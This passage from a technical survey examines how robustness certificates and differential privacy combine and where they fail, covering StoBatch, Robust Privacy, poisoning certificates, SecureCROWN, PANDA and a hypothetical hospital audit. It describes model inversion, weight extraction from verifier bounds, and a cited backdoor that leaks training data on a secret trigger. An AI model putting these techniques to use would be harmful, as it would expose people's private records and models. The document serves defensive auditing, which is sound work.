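StoBatch's accuracy figures may be sound, but because of these problems, the budget calculation does not support the privacy level attached to them. On MNIST at a stated ε of 0.2, StoBatch kept 82.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 41.6% for SecureSGD, an earlier combination of PixelDP and DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy averaged 42.6% across a range of attacks, compared with 19.6% for SecureSGD. Using separate noise for privacy and robustness, as DP-CERT does, is easier to audit.

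### Robust Privacy

Robust Privacy instead derives a privacy guarantee from a robustness certificate. Jin and colleagues rely on the label staying constant within distance r of the submitted input x to hide x from anyone who sees the label. The certificate may fail with probability up to α, which is 0 for a deterministic verifier such as CROWN.

The bound of α/2 on an observer's advantage takes two lines to prove. The observer sees a label and must guess whether it came from x or from some x′ within distance r. If both inputs get the same label, the guess is no better than a coin toss. If they don't, the guess may always be right, but this happens with probability at most α. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at most

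(1 − α) · ½ + α = ½ + α/2.

The proof is correct, but the certificate may only describe stability that the network already had. Smoothing the lender's network gave a radius of 22 at an income of 28 without changing any labels, so someone who sees the label "low" learns exactly what they would have learned before smoothing.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues shows the same thing on a larger scale. They trained a classifier on insurance records to flag high-risk patients, then attacked it to find out a patient's age. The attacker knows everything else about the patient, sees a "high-risk" label, and searches for the youngest age that would still get it. The result is a range of possible ages up to 60, and a wider range means more privacy. These are the results with 5,000 noisy copies per query:

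| Smoothing noise σ | Accuracy | Median range of possible ages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.5 years |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 23.4 years |
| 0.6 | 92.9% | 27.7 years |
| 1.0 | 84.2% | 30.0 years |

At σ = 0.1 the median certified radius was already about 5, but the attacker learned as much as before. The range widened only when the noise was large enough to move the boundary between the labels, and by then the classifier was making many more mistakes. A radius guarantees a minimum amount of uncertainty, but a developer has to compare the labels with and without smoothing to find out whether smoothing has added any.

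The second attack was model inversion. The attacker starts with an artificial face, asks the network to classify slightly altered versions, and uses the changes in label to move towards an image that resembles one of the people in the training data. Without protection it succeeded for 73% of the 100 people targeted. With 100 noisy copies per query, the results were:

| Smoothing noise σ | Accuracy | Attack success |
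|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |

At σ = 0.10 the attack's success rate fell to 4%, presumably at a still lower accuracy. Smoothing worked much better here than randomly replacing some of the labels, which left the attack's success rate at 71% with an accuracy of 95.4%. Small probes inside a region with a constant label all return the same answer, so they don't show the attacker which way to move.

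None of these inversion results is a certificate, because the service returned a label for every query without checking whether it could certify a radius. Jin and colleagues also used the attack's recommended settings, so the results don't show how well an attacker would do with larger probes designed to reach past the constant regions. DP-SGD did worse in the same test, with an accuracy of 61.7% when the attack succeeded 17% of the time. But its ε was between 3 million and 115 million, so the comparison doesn't test differential privacy at a level that would protect anyone.

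### What an observer still learns

The guarantee covers only the label. If the lender's service also reports the certified radius, an observer who sees "low" and 22 can subtract 22 from the threshold of 50 and learn that the customer's income is 28. Refusing to answer can also leak information. If the service abstains whenever it cannot certify a radius of 20, an abstention reveals that the income is within 20 of the threshold.

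Several labels about one person reveal more than a single label. Suppose a customer who earns 45 applies alone and gets "low", then applies again with a partner who is known to earn 10 and gets "high". The first label shows only that the customer earns less than 50, but the second adds that the customer earns more than 40. The guarantee still holds, because both answers have a radius of 5 and the observer can't distinguish incomes between 40 and 50. In general, the observer can't rule out incomes within the smallest radius of the true one, and the failure probabilities add up.

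Repeating the same query can reveal more if the service draws fresh noise each time. The certificate assumes a vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, but a real service uses 10 or 100. Its answers will therefore vary near the boundary, and an attacker can estimate the distance to the boundary from the proportion of "low" answers. The service can prevent this by storing its first answer to each query and returning that answer whenever the query is repeated.

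Attackers can also send inputs of their own. The age attack used up to 100 queries per patient to locate the boundary to within 0.01 years. Jin and colleagues tested an attack that trains a copy of the network from its answers. Smoothing made both the copy and the original less accurate, which suggests that much of the protection came from the original giving worse answers.

Jin and colleagues present Robust Privacy as a complement to differentially private training and leave the combination to future work.

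### Group privacy as a defence against poisoning

Differentially private training by itself gives some robustness against an attacker who poisons the training data. When δ = 0, group privacy guarantees that changing k records changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^(kε). This leads to the same condition as PixelDP's, with training runs in place of noisy inputs.

Suppose someone repeats the private training many times and the networks vote on a label. If A's share of the vote is s_A and B's is s_B, adding or removing k records cannot change the winner as long as

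k < ln(s_A/s_B) / (2ε).

For shares of 90% and 10%, this certifies 10 records at ε = 0.1 and one record at ε = 1. At ε = 3, the level in the DP-CERT experiments, it certifies none. Replacing a record counts as two changes.

The poisoning certificate applies to the vote, which has a much weaker privacy guarantee than one network. If 100 networks each have ε = 0.1 and all train on the same records, basic composition bounds the total ε of their joint answer at 10. A developer who releases only one network can quote its ε of 0.1 but not the poisoning certificate. To quote both guarantees for the vote, the developer has to use the total ε for all the networks.

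### Backdoors and the full privacy profile

Group privacy wastes much of what an accountant knows, because it starts from a single pair of ε and δ. A training procedure satisfies many such pairs at once. Its privacy profile lists them all, giving the smallest valid δ(ε) for each ε. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, published in May 2026, turns the whole profile into a robustness certificate. If the winning label has a share of at least p₁ and every other label has at most p₂, the winner cannot change when

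max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the lowest share an attacker can push the winner down to. One minus the second term is the highest share a rival can reach. Here δ(ε) is the profile for k changed records, and ε can be negative.

The paper's DP-SGD settings for CIFAR-10 show the size of this gain. Each step samples an average of 128 of the 50,000 images, a fraction of 0.00256, and the noise multiplier is 3. According to the paper, a step then behaves much like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3/0.00256, or about 1,170, where one record can contribute at most 1. The attacker's information accumulates over the 3,125 steps in 8 passes through the data, so the whole run behaves like noise with standard deviation 1,170/√3,125, or about 21.

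With that approximation, we can measure the smoothing radius in records. For vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 21 · Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 21 · 1.28, so the vote tolerates about 26 added or removed records. The same run has an ε of about 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and at those values the simple group privacy condition certifies only 7 records.

The main purpose of the method is to cover backdoors. For these, each vote comes from a newly trained network that classifies a noisy copy of the input. The accountant combines the profile of the training with that of the input noise, in the way it would combine two steps of DP-SGD. In the Gaussian approximation, the label is safe if

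(k/21)² + (r/σ)² < 1.28².

A single limit covers changes to the training data and to the input, so allowing more of one leaves less room for the other. With σ = 0.25 and no poisoning, the certified radius is 0.32. It falls to 0.21 if the attacker can also add or remove 20 records, and beyond 26 records no radius can be certified.

The method also works with deep partition aggregation, the scheme mentioned earlier that trains one network on each part of the dataset. With N parts, k changed records can affect at most k networks. Choosing one network at random therefore has a profile with δ = k/N for ε ≥ 0, and adding input noise with profile δ_b gives

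δ(ε) = k/N + (1 − k/N) · δ_b(ε).

With 100 parts and the same vote shares and input noise, the radius is 0.32 with no changed records, 0.27 with 10, 0.13 with 30 and zero with 40. Unlike in the DP-SGD count, a replaced record counts as one change here if it stays in the same part.

Partitioning also shows why a certificate against poisoning is no evidence of privacy. For one record and 100 parts, δ is 0.01. With a dataset of 50,000 records, that is 500 times the limit of one over the number of records. The individual networks can also memorise their records freely.

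The paper tested both kinds of training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a network pretrained on public photographs. Its certificates for DP-SGD were stronger than those from earlier accounting methods, though they weakened as training went on. It also produced joint certificates on both datasets. The method takes considerable computation, because estimating the vote shares for DP-SGD means training many networks, and covering k additions or removals means checking k + 1 combinations of the two. The backdoor certificates from parameter bounds avoid this computation.

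The paper also corrects an earlier poisoning certificate for DP-SGD by Liu and colleagues. Their proof assumed that changing k records could move the sum of clipped gradients by at most the clipping limit, which is the bound for one record. The correct bound is k times as large, so the original certificates were stronger than the proof justified. An auditor checking a poisoning certificate derived from differential privacy should check that step first.

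| Conversion | Takes in | Gives out | Leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | Noise that makes scores private with respect to the input's features; average scores | A distance within which the averaged classifier's label is constant | Training records; training against poisoning |
| Gaussian smoothing | Gaussian noise on the input; vote shares | A larger L2 radius for the smoothed classifier | Training records; training against poisoning |
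| StoBatch | Laplace noise on inputs, first-layer outputs and labels | A robustness certificate and a claimed ε for training | Training records at the stated ε, because the budget is too low |
| Robust Privacy | A certified radius around a queried input | A limit on telling that input from others within the radius, given one label | Anything the label rules out; training records |
| Group privacy | ε of the training procedure; vote shares over many runs | A number of poisoned records that cannot change the vote | Changes to the input; privacy at the single-run ε if the vote is released |
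| Full privacy profiles | Profiles of the training and of the input noise; vote shares | A joint certificate for k changed records and an input change of up to r | Privacy at the single-run ε if the vote is released |

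## Verifying without revealing the weights or the data

A verifier such as CROWN needs every weight of the network and the exact input, and often nobody is allowed to see both. A company that sells a diagnostic network may treat its weights as a trade secret, while a hospital that wants to check the network on its patients' scans may be barred from sharing the scans. Weights can also reveal training records, so a hospital that trained its own network may want to withhold the weights even from a regulator.

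Cryptography offers two methods for verifying a network without revealing its weights or the data. In secure two-party computation, two parties calculate a result from their separate secrets, and neither learns anything beyond the agreed output. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party (the prover) convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Proofs about networks usually start with a commitment, a short string that the owner computes from the weights and publishes. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the owner cannot later claim to have computed it from different ones.

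### SecureCROWN

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, which runs CROWN as a secure two-party computation. The model owner holds the weights, and the data owner holds the input, the radius r and the two labels to compare. Both know the number of layers and their sizes. Only the data owner receives the output, which is CROWN's lower bound on the margin.

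The parties split every secret number into two random-looking shares. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 100, and the model owner has a weight of 3. It keeps 81 and sends 22 to the data owner, because 81 + 22 = 103, which wraps around to 3. Neither share alone reveals anything about the weight. To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares.

Multiplication needs help from a dealer, who gives the parties shares of two random numbers and of their product. Say the random numbers are 40 and 17, with product 680, or 80 after wrapping. To multiply the weight 3 by an input of 5, the parties reveal only the differences 3 − 40 and 5 − 17, which wrap to 63 and 88. The product is then

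80 + 88 · 40 + 63 · 17 + 63 · 88 = 10,215,

which wraps to 15. The parties do this calculation on their shares, so neither sees the 15. SecureCROWN works the same way but wraps around at 2⁶⁴.

CROWN also has to know whether each neuron's input can be negative, positive or both, because this determines the lines that enclose the ReLU. Neither party can read a sign from its share. Song and colleagues therefore replace the three cases with one formula for the slope, where l and u are the bounds on the neuron's input:

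slope = ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l) + 0.0001).

The slope is 0 if the input is always negative and almost exactly 1 if it is always positive. For the small network from the beginning, with l = −2 and u = 2, the slope is almost exactly ½, as in ordinary CROWN. The last term prevents division by zero.

Each ReLU in the formula still requires a secure comparison with zero. To prepare for each comparison, the dealer has to supply at least 8,192 bits of random keys, versus 192 bits for a multiplication. Preparation for the largest network came to 31 GB. Judging by the preparation each operation needs, matrix products account for less than 1 GB of this. Almost all the rest must be for comparisons, including those that round the result of each multiplication. Once the calculation starts, matrix products use most of the resources as networks grow.

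That network had ten layers of 200 neurons and just under a million weights. One run took between 151 and 200.5 seconds, depending on the connection, and the parties exchanged 604 MB. The smallest network took as little as 0.1 seconds. Delay matters more than bandwidth because the parties exchange messages many times. Each run compares only two labels, so certifying one image against all nine rival labels by running the comparisons separately would take 23 to 30 minutes on the largest network.

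SecureCROWN gave the same verdict as ordinary CROWN in every test. The bounds usually differed by far less than 1%, although the average difference was 9% in one setting where every verdict was "unknown".

This agreement does not prove that SecureCROWN is sound. The extra 0.0001 in the formula makes the slope slightly too small. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line reaches only 1.99995 at z = 2, where the ReLU is 2, so it is no longer a valid upper bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict could change when the margin is very close to zero, and they leave a provably sound version to future work. Until then, a user can guard against this by calculating the largest possible error for the network and accepting only bounds that exceed it.

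The privacy guarantee assumes that both parties follow the protocol, though they may try to learn more from the messages they receive. It also assumes that the dealer does not share the random numbers with either party. Someone who knew the dealer had chosen 40 could recover the weight from the revealed difference.

Song and colleagues estimated the overhead of protection against cheating by running the same algorithm in a general-purpose system. On a five-layer network, this protection raised the running time from 183 to 586 seconds and the data exchanged from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. SecureCROWN took 4.3 seconds and exchanged 113 MB without the protection, so a specialised version that included it might need much less time and communication than the general-purpose system.

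Even with that protection, the model owner could enter the weights of a different, more robust network, because SecureCROWN does not tie its result to the network the company actually uses.

### PANDA

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PANDA, which produces a zero-knowledge proof about committed weights. The input and r are public, so PANDA suits public test images better than patients' scans. In return, anyone can check the proof, and a dishonest owner cannot forge one.

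PANDA works as follows:

1. The owner runs CROWN privately and records every intermediate result.
2. The owner commits to the weights and to this record.
3. The owner proves that each step in the record follows from the earlier ones. Some proofs cover matrix arithmetic, and others use tables of permitted values to check signs and rounding.
4. The owner proves that the lines around each neuron's activation function are valid.
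5. The owner proves that the final bound meets a public limit.

This saves work because checking a line is easier than finding one. For a ReLU, the upper line only has to meet the function at both ends of the neuron's range. In the small network, ½(z + 2) equals 0 at z = −2 and 2 at z = 2, which matches the ReLU. An S-shaped function such as tanh could cross the line between the two ends, so PANDA also checks the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line.

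The main earlier system, FairProof, lists every combination of active and inactive neurons, and their number grows exponentially. Zhong and colleagues compared the two:

| Network | System | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, layers of 8 and 2 neurons | FairProof | 66 s | 0.02 s | 19 KB |
| Adult, layers of 8 and 2 neurons | PANDA | 35 s | 1.2 s | 4 MB |
| MNIST, 20 hidden neurons | FairProof | No proof in five attempts | – | – |
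| MNIST, 20 hidden neurons | PANDA | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| MNIST, 3,072 hidden neurons, ReLU | PANDA | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| MNIST, 3,072 hidden neurons, tanh | PANDA | 334 s | 14 s | 32 MB |

FairProof's attempts on the MNIST network either ran for over an hour or used more than 512 GB of memory. PANDA's largest networks have 2.9 million weights and biases. Ordinary CROWN takes about 0.4 seconds on them, and the proof for the ReLU version takes roughly 500 times as long.

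PANDA's released code leaves out the zero-knowledge part of the cryptography, and Zhong and colleagues warn against using the code to protect confidential weights. They estimate that adding the zero-knowledge part would increase the proving time by a small constant factor.

The second gap is rounding. PANDA converts all numbers to integers, and nobody has proved that its bounds remain sound after this conversion. In the tests, it certified everything that CROWN certified, but its bounds differed by about 6% on average for the largest tanh network. Zhong and colleagues point to another 2026 system, Azkaban, which accounts for rounding soundly, but its proofs are slower and larger.

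The public limit in step 5 could also make PANDA useful for training privacy. A proof that the margin stays above LUCID's threshold would establish LDCP. But the owner would also have to prove that the threshold is correct, which would mean putting LUCID's long search inside a zero-knowledge proof. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### Proofs of private training

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* that differential privacy includes no way to prove that anyone applied it. An auditor can attack the finished model, but this only gives a lower bound on ε. In one case, the attacks established a lower bound of 1.6, while the theoretical upper bound was 8.

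Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* that no audit based only on queries can do better than this against a dishonest trainer. The trainer can add a backdoor that returns the training data whenever the query contains a valid digital signature. Without the secret signing key, an auditor has practically no chance of triggering it.

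*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a zero-knowledge proof that a model's owner followed DP-SGD. The owner commits to the training data and to a random number. The auditor replies with another random number, and the two are combined into a seed for the noise. This prevents the owner from choosing convenient noise and the auditor from reconstructing the noise and removing it. The owner then proves that every training step used the seed correctly and followed DP-SGD.

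The joint seed also helps an auditor account for discarded networks, which count toward the privacy budget too. An owner who trains ten networks needs ten seeds to prove all ten runs, so an auditor who counts the seeds can insist that the stated ε cover every run.

Shamsabadi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91% accuracy and ε = 0.55 in about 100 hours. Their proof assumes the privacy accounting is correct, and their code shuffles the data, so the mismatch described earlier for DP-SGD applies to the stated ε.

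Later systems reduce the work of checking. In *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026), each training step extends a single proof, which stays at 3 to 4 KB and takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to check however long training lasts. The owner's work still grows with the amount of data.

Bell and colleagues avoid replaying the training. Their method is for convex models such as logistic regression, which have one best solution. The owner can search for it by any method, then proves that the gradient at the result is close to zero and that the right noise was added. A regularization term limits the solution's sensitivity, which is how far it moves when one record changes. On a problem the size of MNIST, their proof took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the earlier approach. Their method does not apply to training a whole ReLU network. *PAC to the Future* (2026) extends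 zero-knowledge proofs to PAC privacy, an alternative to differential privacy.

### Linking the two proofs

A model owner could prove that one network was trained privately and that a different network is robust. Tying both proofs to the same commitment to the weights would rule this out. The training proof would show that the committed weights came from running DP-SGD on the committed dataset, and the robustness proof would show that the network with those weights assigns the same label to every point within distance r of an input. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) describes how a third kind of proof can then show customers that each answer comes from the committed network.

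Nobody appears to have built this link between private training and robustness. Luck and colleagues compared nine certification systems in July 2026. Each certified only one property, which was differential privacy in just one case.

These parts cannot yet be combined directly. The commitments in Confidential-DPproof depend on one auditor's secret key, so only that auditor can check them. VeriDP and PANDA would be easier to combine because both use polynomial commitments that anyone can check. If their formats differ, the owner must also prove that both commitments contain the same weights.

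Rounding also needs a proof, because PANDA may round the weights more coarsely than the training system did, and its result would then apply to a slightly different network. Rounding does not weaken differential privacy, because it is post-processing. The simplest solution is for the owner to round the weights after private training, prove that the rounding was done correctly, and then certify and deploy only the rounded network.

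A complete chain would still not establish where the training data came from. Luck and colleagues show that a dishonest provider can forge training data so that an honestly trained model passes an audit and then behaves differently in use. A hospital could also prove that its last training stage was private while using features from an earlier network that memorised the same patients. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the committed dataset is the real one and that it includes every use of the patients' records.

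### What the published results reveal

SecureCROWN reveals only the bound, but the bound is an exact number that depends on the weights, and the data owner chooses the input and r.

Consider the lender's network, which scores "high" as the income minus m. For an income of 90 and r = 20, the lowest margin is 70 − m. A customer who receives the bound 20 can work out that m is 50. A customer who also knows that two of the three training incomes are 20 and 30 can calculate the third:

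3 · 50 − 20 − 30 = 100.

One verification has revealed the entire model and a training record, even though the cryptography worked perfectly.

The bound can also reveal the customer's income. If the customer passes the result and r on to the lender, the lender can add 20, 20 and 50 to get 90.

Larger networks take more queries. With a very small r, the bound is almost exactly the network's margin at that input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so around most inputs the margin of an MNIST classifier is a weighted sum of 784 pixels plus a constant. An attacker can recover the 784 weights and the constant with 785 queries, one for the original image and one for each slightly changed pixel. Repeating this in other regions shows where the weights change, which gives information about individual hidden neurons.

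Banning small values of r may not prevent this. For the small network at (0, 0), CROWN's bound is 1 at r = 0.5 and −0.5 at r = 1. The bound falls linearly with r, so an attacker can extrapolate back to r = 0 and get the exact margin of 2.5.

Releasing only "certified" or "unknown" reveals much less per query, at most one bit, so recovering 12,000 unrelated weights of 14 bits each would take at least 168,000 queries. SecureCROWN could limit its output this way with one more secure comparison at the end, and that comparison could require the bound to exceed the safety margin for numerical errors.

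Repeated queries can still reveal a small secret quickly. At an income of 90, the lender's network is certifiable only for r below 40. An attacker who starts with a range of 0 to 100 and halves it with each query can find this limit to within 0.1 after ten answers. This gives m with the same precision and the third person's income to within 0.3. Fixing r at 20 does not help, because the attacker can vary the income instead and find that certification starts just above 70. The owner has to limit the number of queries or fix the list of inputs in advance.

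PANDA's proofs reveal only that the bound meets the public limit. If the limit is always zero, each proof shows only that the input passed. An owner who instead publishes the tightest limit the proof allows reveals as much as SecureCROWN does. Missing proofs can also reveal information. If an auditor asks about 100 inputs and receives 93 proofs, the other seven inputs probably have small margins or loose bounds.

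As explained earlier, differentially private training solves this problem for training records if the verified inputs are public. The bounds can still help a competitor copy the weights, which differential privacy is not designed to protect.

None of these methods changes the answers a network gives in use, so a membership inference attacker can query a network that has a PANDA proof exactly as before. A patient whose scan stayed hidden during SecureCROWN's verification will still reveal it when asking for a diagnosis, unless the service also runs the prediction as a secure computation.

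## Checking a combined certificate

Suppose a supplier offers a hospital a service that predicts which patients will need readmission within 30 days. (The case and its figures are hypothetical.) The supplier's whole claim is that the service is "certified robust and private, with r = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and 99.9% confidence." The hospital's auditor has to accept or reject this claim.

The supplier had 20,000 admission records and used a code computed from each admission number to assign the record to one of 100 parts. It then trained a small network on each part, using 20 features scaled to between 0 and 1. The service answers a query in two steps:

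1. Each network classifies 1,000 noisy copies of the patient's features, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, and votes for its most common label.
2. The exponential mechanism picks the answer from the vote counts, with ε = 0.1.

One record can change only one vote, so each answer is differentially private with ε = 0.1. If one label leads by v votes, the service returns it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.05v)). The supplier tested 1,000 patients whose outcomes it knew:

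| Vote | Test patients | Majority label correct | Chance that the service returns the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 700 | 651 | 98.2% |
| 70 to 30 | 200 | 150 | 88.1% |
| 55 to 45 | 100 | 55 | 62.2% |

The majority label is right for 85.6% of patients, but the service's noisy answers are right 82.9% of the time. For the 700 patients in the top row, the supplier also certified that the votes of all 90 majority networks stay the same when the input changes by at most r = 0.2.

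### The claim sheet

The auditor's first job is to replace the one-line claim with a precise one.

| Entry | Supplier's claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Property | "Robust and private" | Differential privacy for each answer; stable votes from 90 networks around certain inputs |
| Neighbouring datasets | Not stated | Datasets that differ in one admission, not one patient |
| Perturbation set | r = 0.2 | L2 distance of up to 0.2 over 20 scaled features |
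| Seed and data order | Not stated | Privacy: any seed. Robustness: only these 100 trained networks |
| Inputs covered | Not stated | Privacy: any input. Robustness: the neighbourhoods of 700 test patients |
| Failure probabilities | 99.9% confidence | 99.9% for each smoothed prediction, with no useful figure for all of them together; δ = 0 |
| Queries allowed | No limit | Ten answers in total, if ε may not exceed 1 |
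| Accuracy after noise | 85.6% | 82.9% |

The auditor should reject the claim as written. Some entries are easy to repair, but the query limit may make the service useless to a hospital.

For future patients, the robustness entry is only an estimate from a sample. If they resemble the test patients, about 70% of them should be certifiable, give or take three percentage points. The service would still have to run the certification for each new patient.

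### Many predictions and many answers

The 99.9% confidence applies to each smoothed prediction separately. The supplier tested 100 networks on 1,000 patients, which makes 100,000 predictions, so up to 100 false certificates would be unsurprising.

The union bound says that the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the tests' separate error probabilities. To be 99% confident that every certificate is correct, the supplier has to limit the error probability of each of the 100,000 tests to 0.01/100,000, or 10⁻⁷. The sum must include every test the supplier ran, not only the ones that passed.

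This stricter level reduces the certified radius only slightly. If all n noisy copies get the same label, the true share of that label is at least α^(1/n), with confidence 1 − α. For 1,000 copies, this lower bound is 99.3% at α = 0.001 and 98.4% at α = 10⁻⁷. With two labels, the certified radius is 0.1 · Φ⁻¹(lower bound), so it falls from 0.246 to 0.214. The claimed r of 0.2 therefore still holds wherever all the copies agree.

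Privacy losses leave less margin, since ten answers already bring the total to ε = 1. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft guide for the US standards agency, reports a consensus that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments have used values up to 20, but experiments show that the upper end of that range does not always give meaningful privacy.

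If the hospital asks about 1,000 patients a year, the total is ε = 100. The advanced composition theorem gives a lower figure in exchange for a small δ. For k answers, the total is at most

ε√(2k · ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With k = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 27, which is still too high. The limit must also cover all customers together, because two hospitals with ten answers each could combine them. The supplier can store answers so that a repeated query uses no more of the budget, but each new patient does. Training with DP-SGD would avoid the problem, because its ε covers any number of answers.

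### Three probabilities that do not merge

Suppose another supplier combines a smoothed classifier at 99.9% confidence, private training with δ = 10⁻⁶, and a Sphynx certificate with 90% coverage. It is tempting to add 0.001, 0.000001 and 0.1 and report "about 90% certainty". The sum has no useful meaning, because the three numbers describe different kinds of failure:

| Quantity | What is random | What a failure means | How to reduce it |
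|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a confidence level | The noisy copies drawn during certification | The certified radius may be too large | Draw more copies |
| δ | The noise in training or in the answers | An output's probability may exceed the e^ε limit by up to δ | Add more noise or accept a larger ε |
| Missing coverage | The records whose leave-one-out networks the developer trained | Some people's networks lie outside the proof | Train more of those networks |

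The theorem behind a correct (ε, δ) guarantee is true, and δ is part of the guarantee itself. Sosnin and colleagues describe δ as allowing "a small probability of failure", which makes it sound like an error rate for the certificate.

Missing coverage affects particular people, who stay outside the proof however often anyone uses the model.

Quantities of the same kind can be added. If a robustness certificate has 99% confidence and a statistical audit has 95%, both hold with at least 94% confidence, because their failure probabilities of 1% and 5% add up to 6%. The δ values of several private releases from one dataset can also be added. A failure probability can be included in δ only if it comes from the private procedure's own random choices and the same bound holds for every dataset. Even then, a failure probability of 0.001 would be 20 times the usual limit on δ of 1/20,000.

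### Whose data can change

A service that predicts readmissions will have several records for many patients. If one patient's five admissions went to five different parts, that patient can change five votes. The privacy loss is then up to 0.5 per answer, or up to 5 for ten answers.

Near and Darais call this choice the unit of privacy, and warn that two guarantees with the same ε and δ are not directly comparable if their units differ. Computing the code from the patient number instead of the admission number fixes the problem here. All of a patient's records then go to the same part, and the ε = 0.1 guarantee covers all of them together.

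How the supplier forms the parts also matters. If it had cut the file into blocks of 200 rows, removing the first record would move every later record up one place and change all 100 training sets. In the worst case, all 100 votes would change and the privacy loss per answer would be 10. Replacing a record would still change only one part. So the same code can be private if neighbouring datasets are defined by replacing a record, but give almost no protection if they are defined by removing one.

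Conversely, certificates for removal alone don't cover people who might join. LDCP, as Reshef and colleagues define it, has this gap. The lender's "high" label for an income of 68 survives any one removal, but if a fourth person who earns 200 joins, the average rises to 87.5 and the label becomes "low". The 2ε rule for replaced records in differential privacy has no equivalent for a yes-or-no certificate. An auditor can recognise a removal-only claim because it is defined only over subsets of the training set. The auditor may then find a counterexample by adding a plausible record and retraining.

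A fixed seed causes a similar misunderstanding. The readmission service's privacy proof holds for any seed because the other 99 networks do not depend on the changed record, but the service's robustness certificates cover only the trained networks.

Together, the two give a joint certificate for a patient with 90 certified networks. If one record changes and the other networks keep their weights, at least 89 networks still vote for the label throughout the neighbourhood, and the service returns it with probability at least 98.0%. The certificate is void if the supplier retrains everything with new seeds. AGT's certificates also depend on a fixed data order. An auditor who suspects a supplier of overstating such a result can ask for a few retrained versions. If any of them fails, the general claim is false, but it could still be false if they all pass.

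### Abstentions

The supplier breaks the privacy guarantee if the service answers only when at least 90 networks have certified votes and otherwise returns "no certified answer". Suppose exactly 90 networks have certified votes when a certain patient's record is in the training set, and 89 do without it. The service sometimes returns "readmission" in the first case and never does in the second, so no finite ε bounds the ratio of the two probabilities. LUCID's data-dependent threshold has the same flaw.

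The decision to abstain needs its own noise. Adding Laplace noise with scale 10 to the count of certified networks makes the decision private at ε = 0.1, which raises the total ε per query from 0.1 to 0.2. The noise will often shift the count by more than 10 in either direction, so the service will answer some patients when only 80 networks are certified and turn away others when 95 are. An abstention rule that doesn't depend on the training data, such as refusing any input with a feature outside the range 0 to 1, doesn't increase ε.

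The vote counts in the first table contain no noise either, so the supplier should show them only to a trusted auditor.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounded ones

Privacy proofs assume noise that can take any real value, but a computer can produce only certain values. Suppose it could add only −1.4, −0.3, 0.2 or 1.7 to a count. A true count of 10 would become 8.6, 9.7, 10.2 or 11.7, and a count of 11 would become 9.6, 10.7, 11.2 or 12.7. The two lists have no number in common, so anyone who sees the noisy count can tell whether the true count was 10 or 11.

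Real programs can produce far more values, but there are still gaps between them. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) describes how Mironov used these gaps to attack the Laplace mechanism, and shows that common ways of generating Gaussian noise, which DP-SGD relies on, have the same weakness. One defence is to restrict the noise to whole steps. The paper shows that this defence can also be attacked, by measuring how long the program takes to draw the noise.

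Google's privacy libraries draw noise in whole steps and round the result. According to *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022), this adds a small δ, so a claim of δ = 0 would be wrong. The method is also hard to extend to the exponential mechanism, which the readmission service uses. The paper proposes a replacement that works for any mechanism and keeps δ at zero.

Rounding is a minor risk for this service. The service releases one of two labels, so there are no low-order digits to inspect. Even after a unanimous vote, the losing label has a probability of 0.7%, which ordinary arithmetic handles easily. At ε = 1, that probability would be about 2 · 10⁻²², and a typical random number generator would never pick the losing label.

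Robustness certificates fail in a similar way. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) searched for adversarial examples inside certified radii, where in theory there are none. The attack succeeded over 50% of the time on random linear classifiers and 15% of the time on an MNIST network that a leading verifier had certified. For these figures, a change was small enough if ordinary software computed its size to be within the radius. The paper also studies a stricter version that requires the exact size to be within the radius.

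To prevent rounding error from invalidating the bounds, a verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To three decimals, a third then becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, which contains the true value. An auditor should ask whether the verifier does this and, if it doesn't, can require a radius somewhat larger than the claim, such as the 0.214 computed earlier for a claim of 0.2.

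The deployed program may also differ from the one the supplier verified. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft third part of a standard, warns that moving a network to new hardware can change its numerical precision or the order of its calculations. Order matters because each result is rounded. In the usual 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

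A larger difference could arise if someone reduced the number of noisy copies to save money. At r = 0.2, a network with a certified radius of 0.214 might give the right label to only 56% of the noisy copies. With 1,000 copies, the network then votes wrongly about once in 8,000 queries. If the live service uses 100 copies to answer faster, it votes wrongly about 12% of the time. The weights are identical, so comparing files would not reveal the change. The auditor also has to compare the settings and the data preparation, and rerun some test patients on the live system with its vote counts visible.

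### What attacks can show

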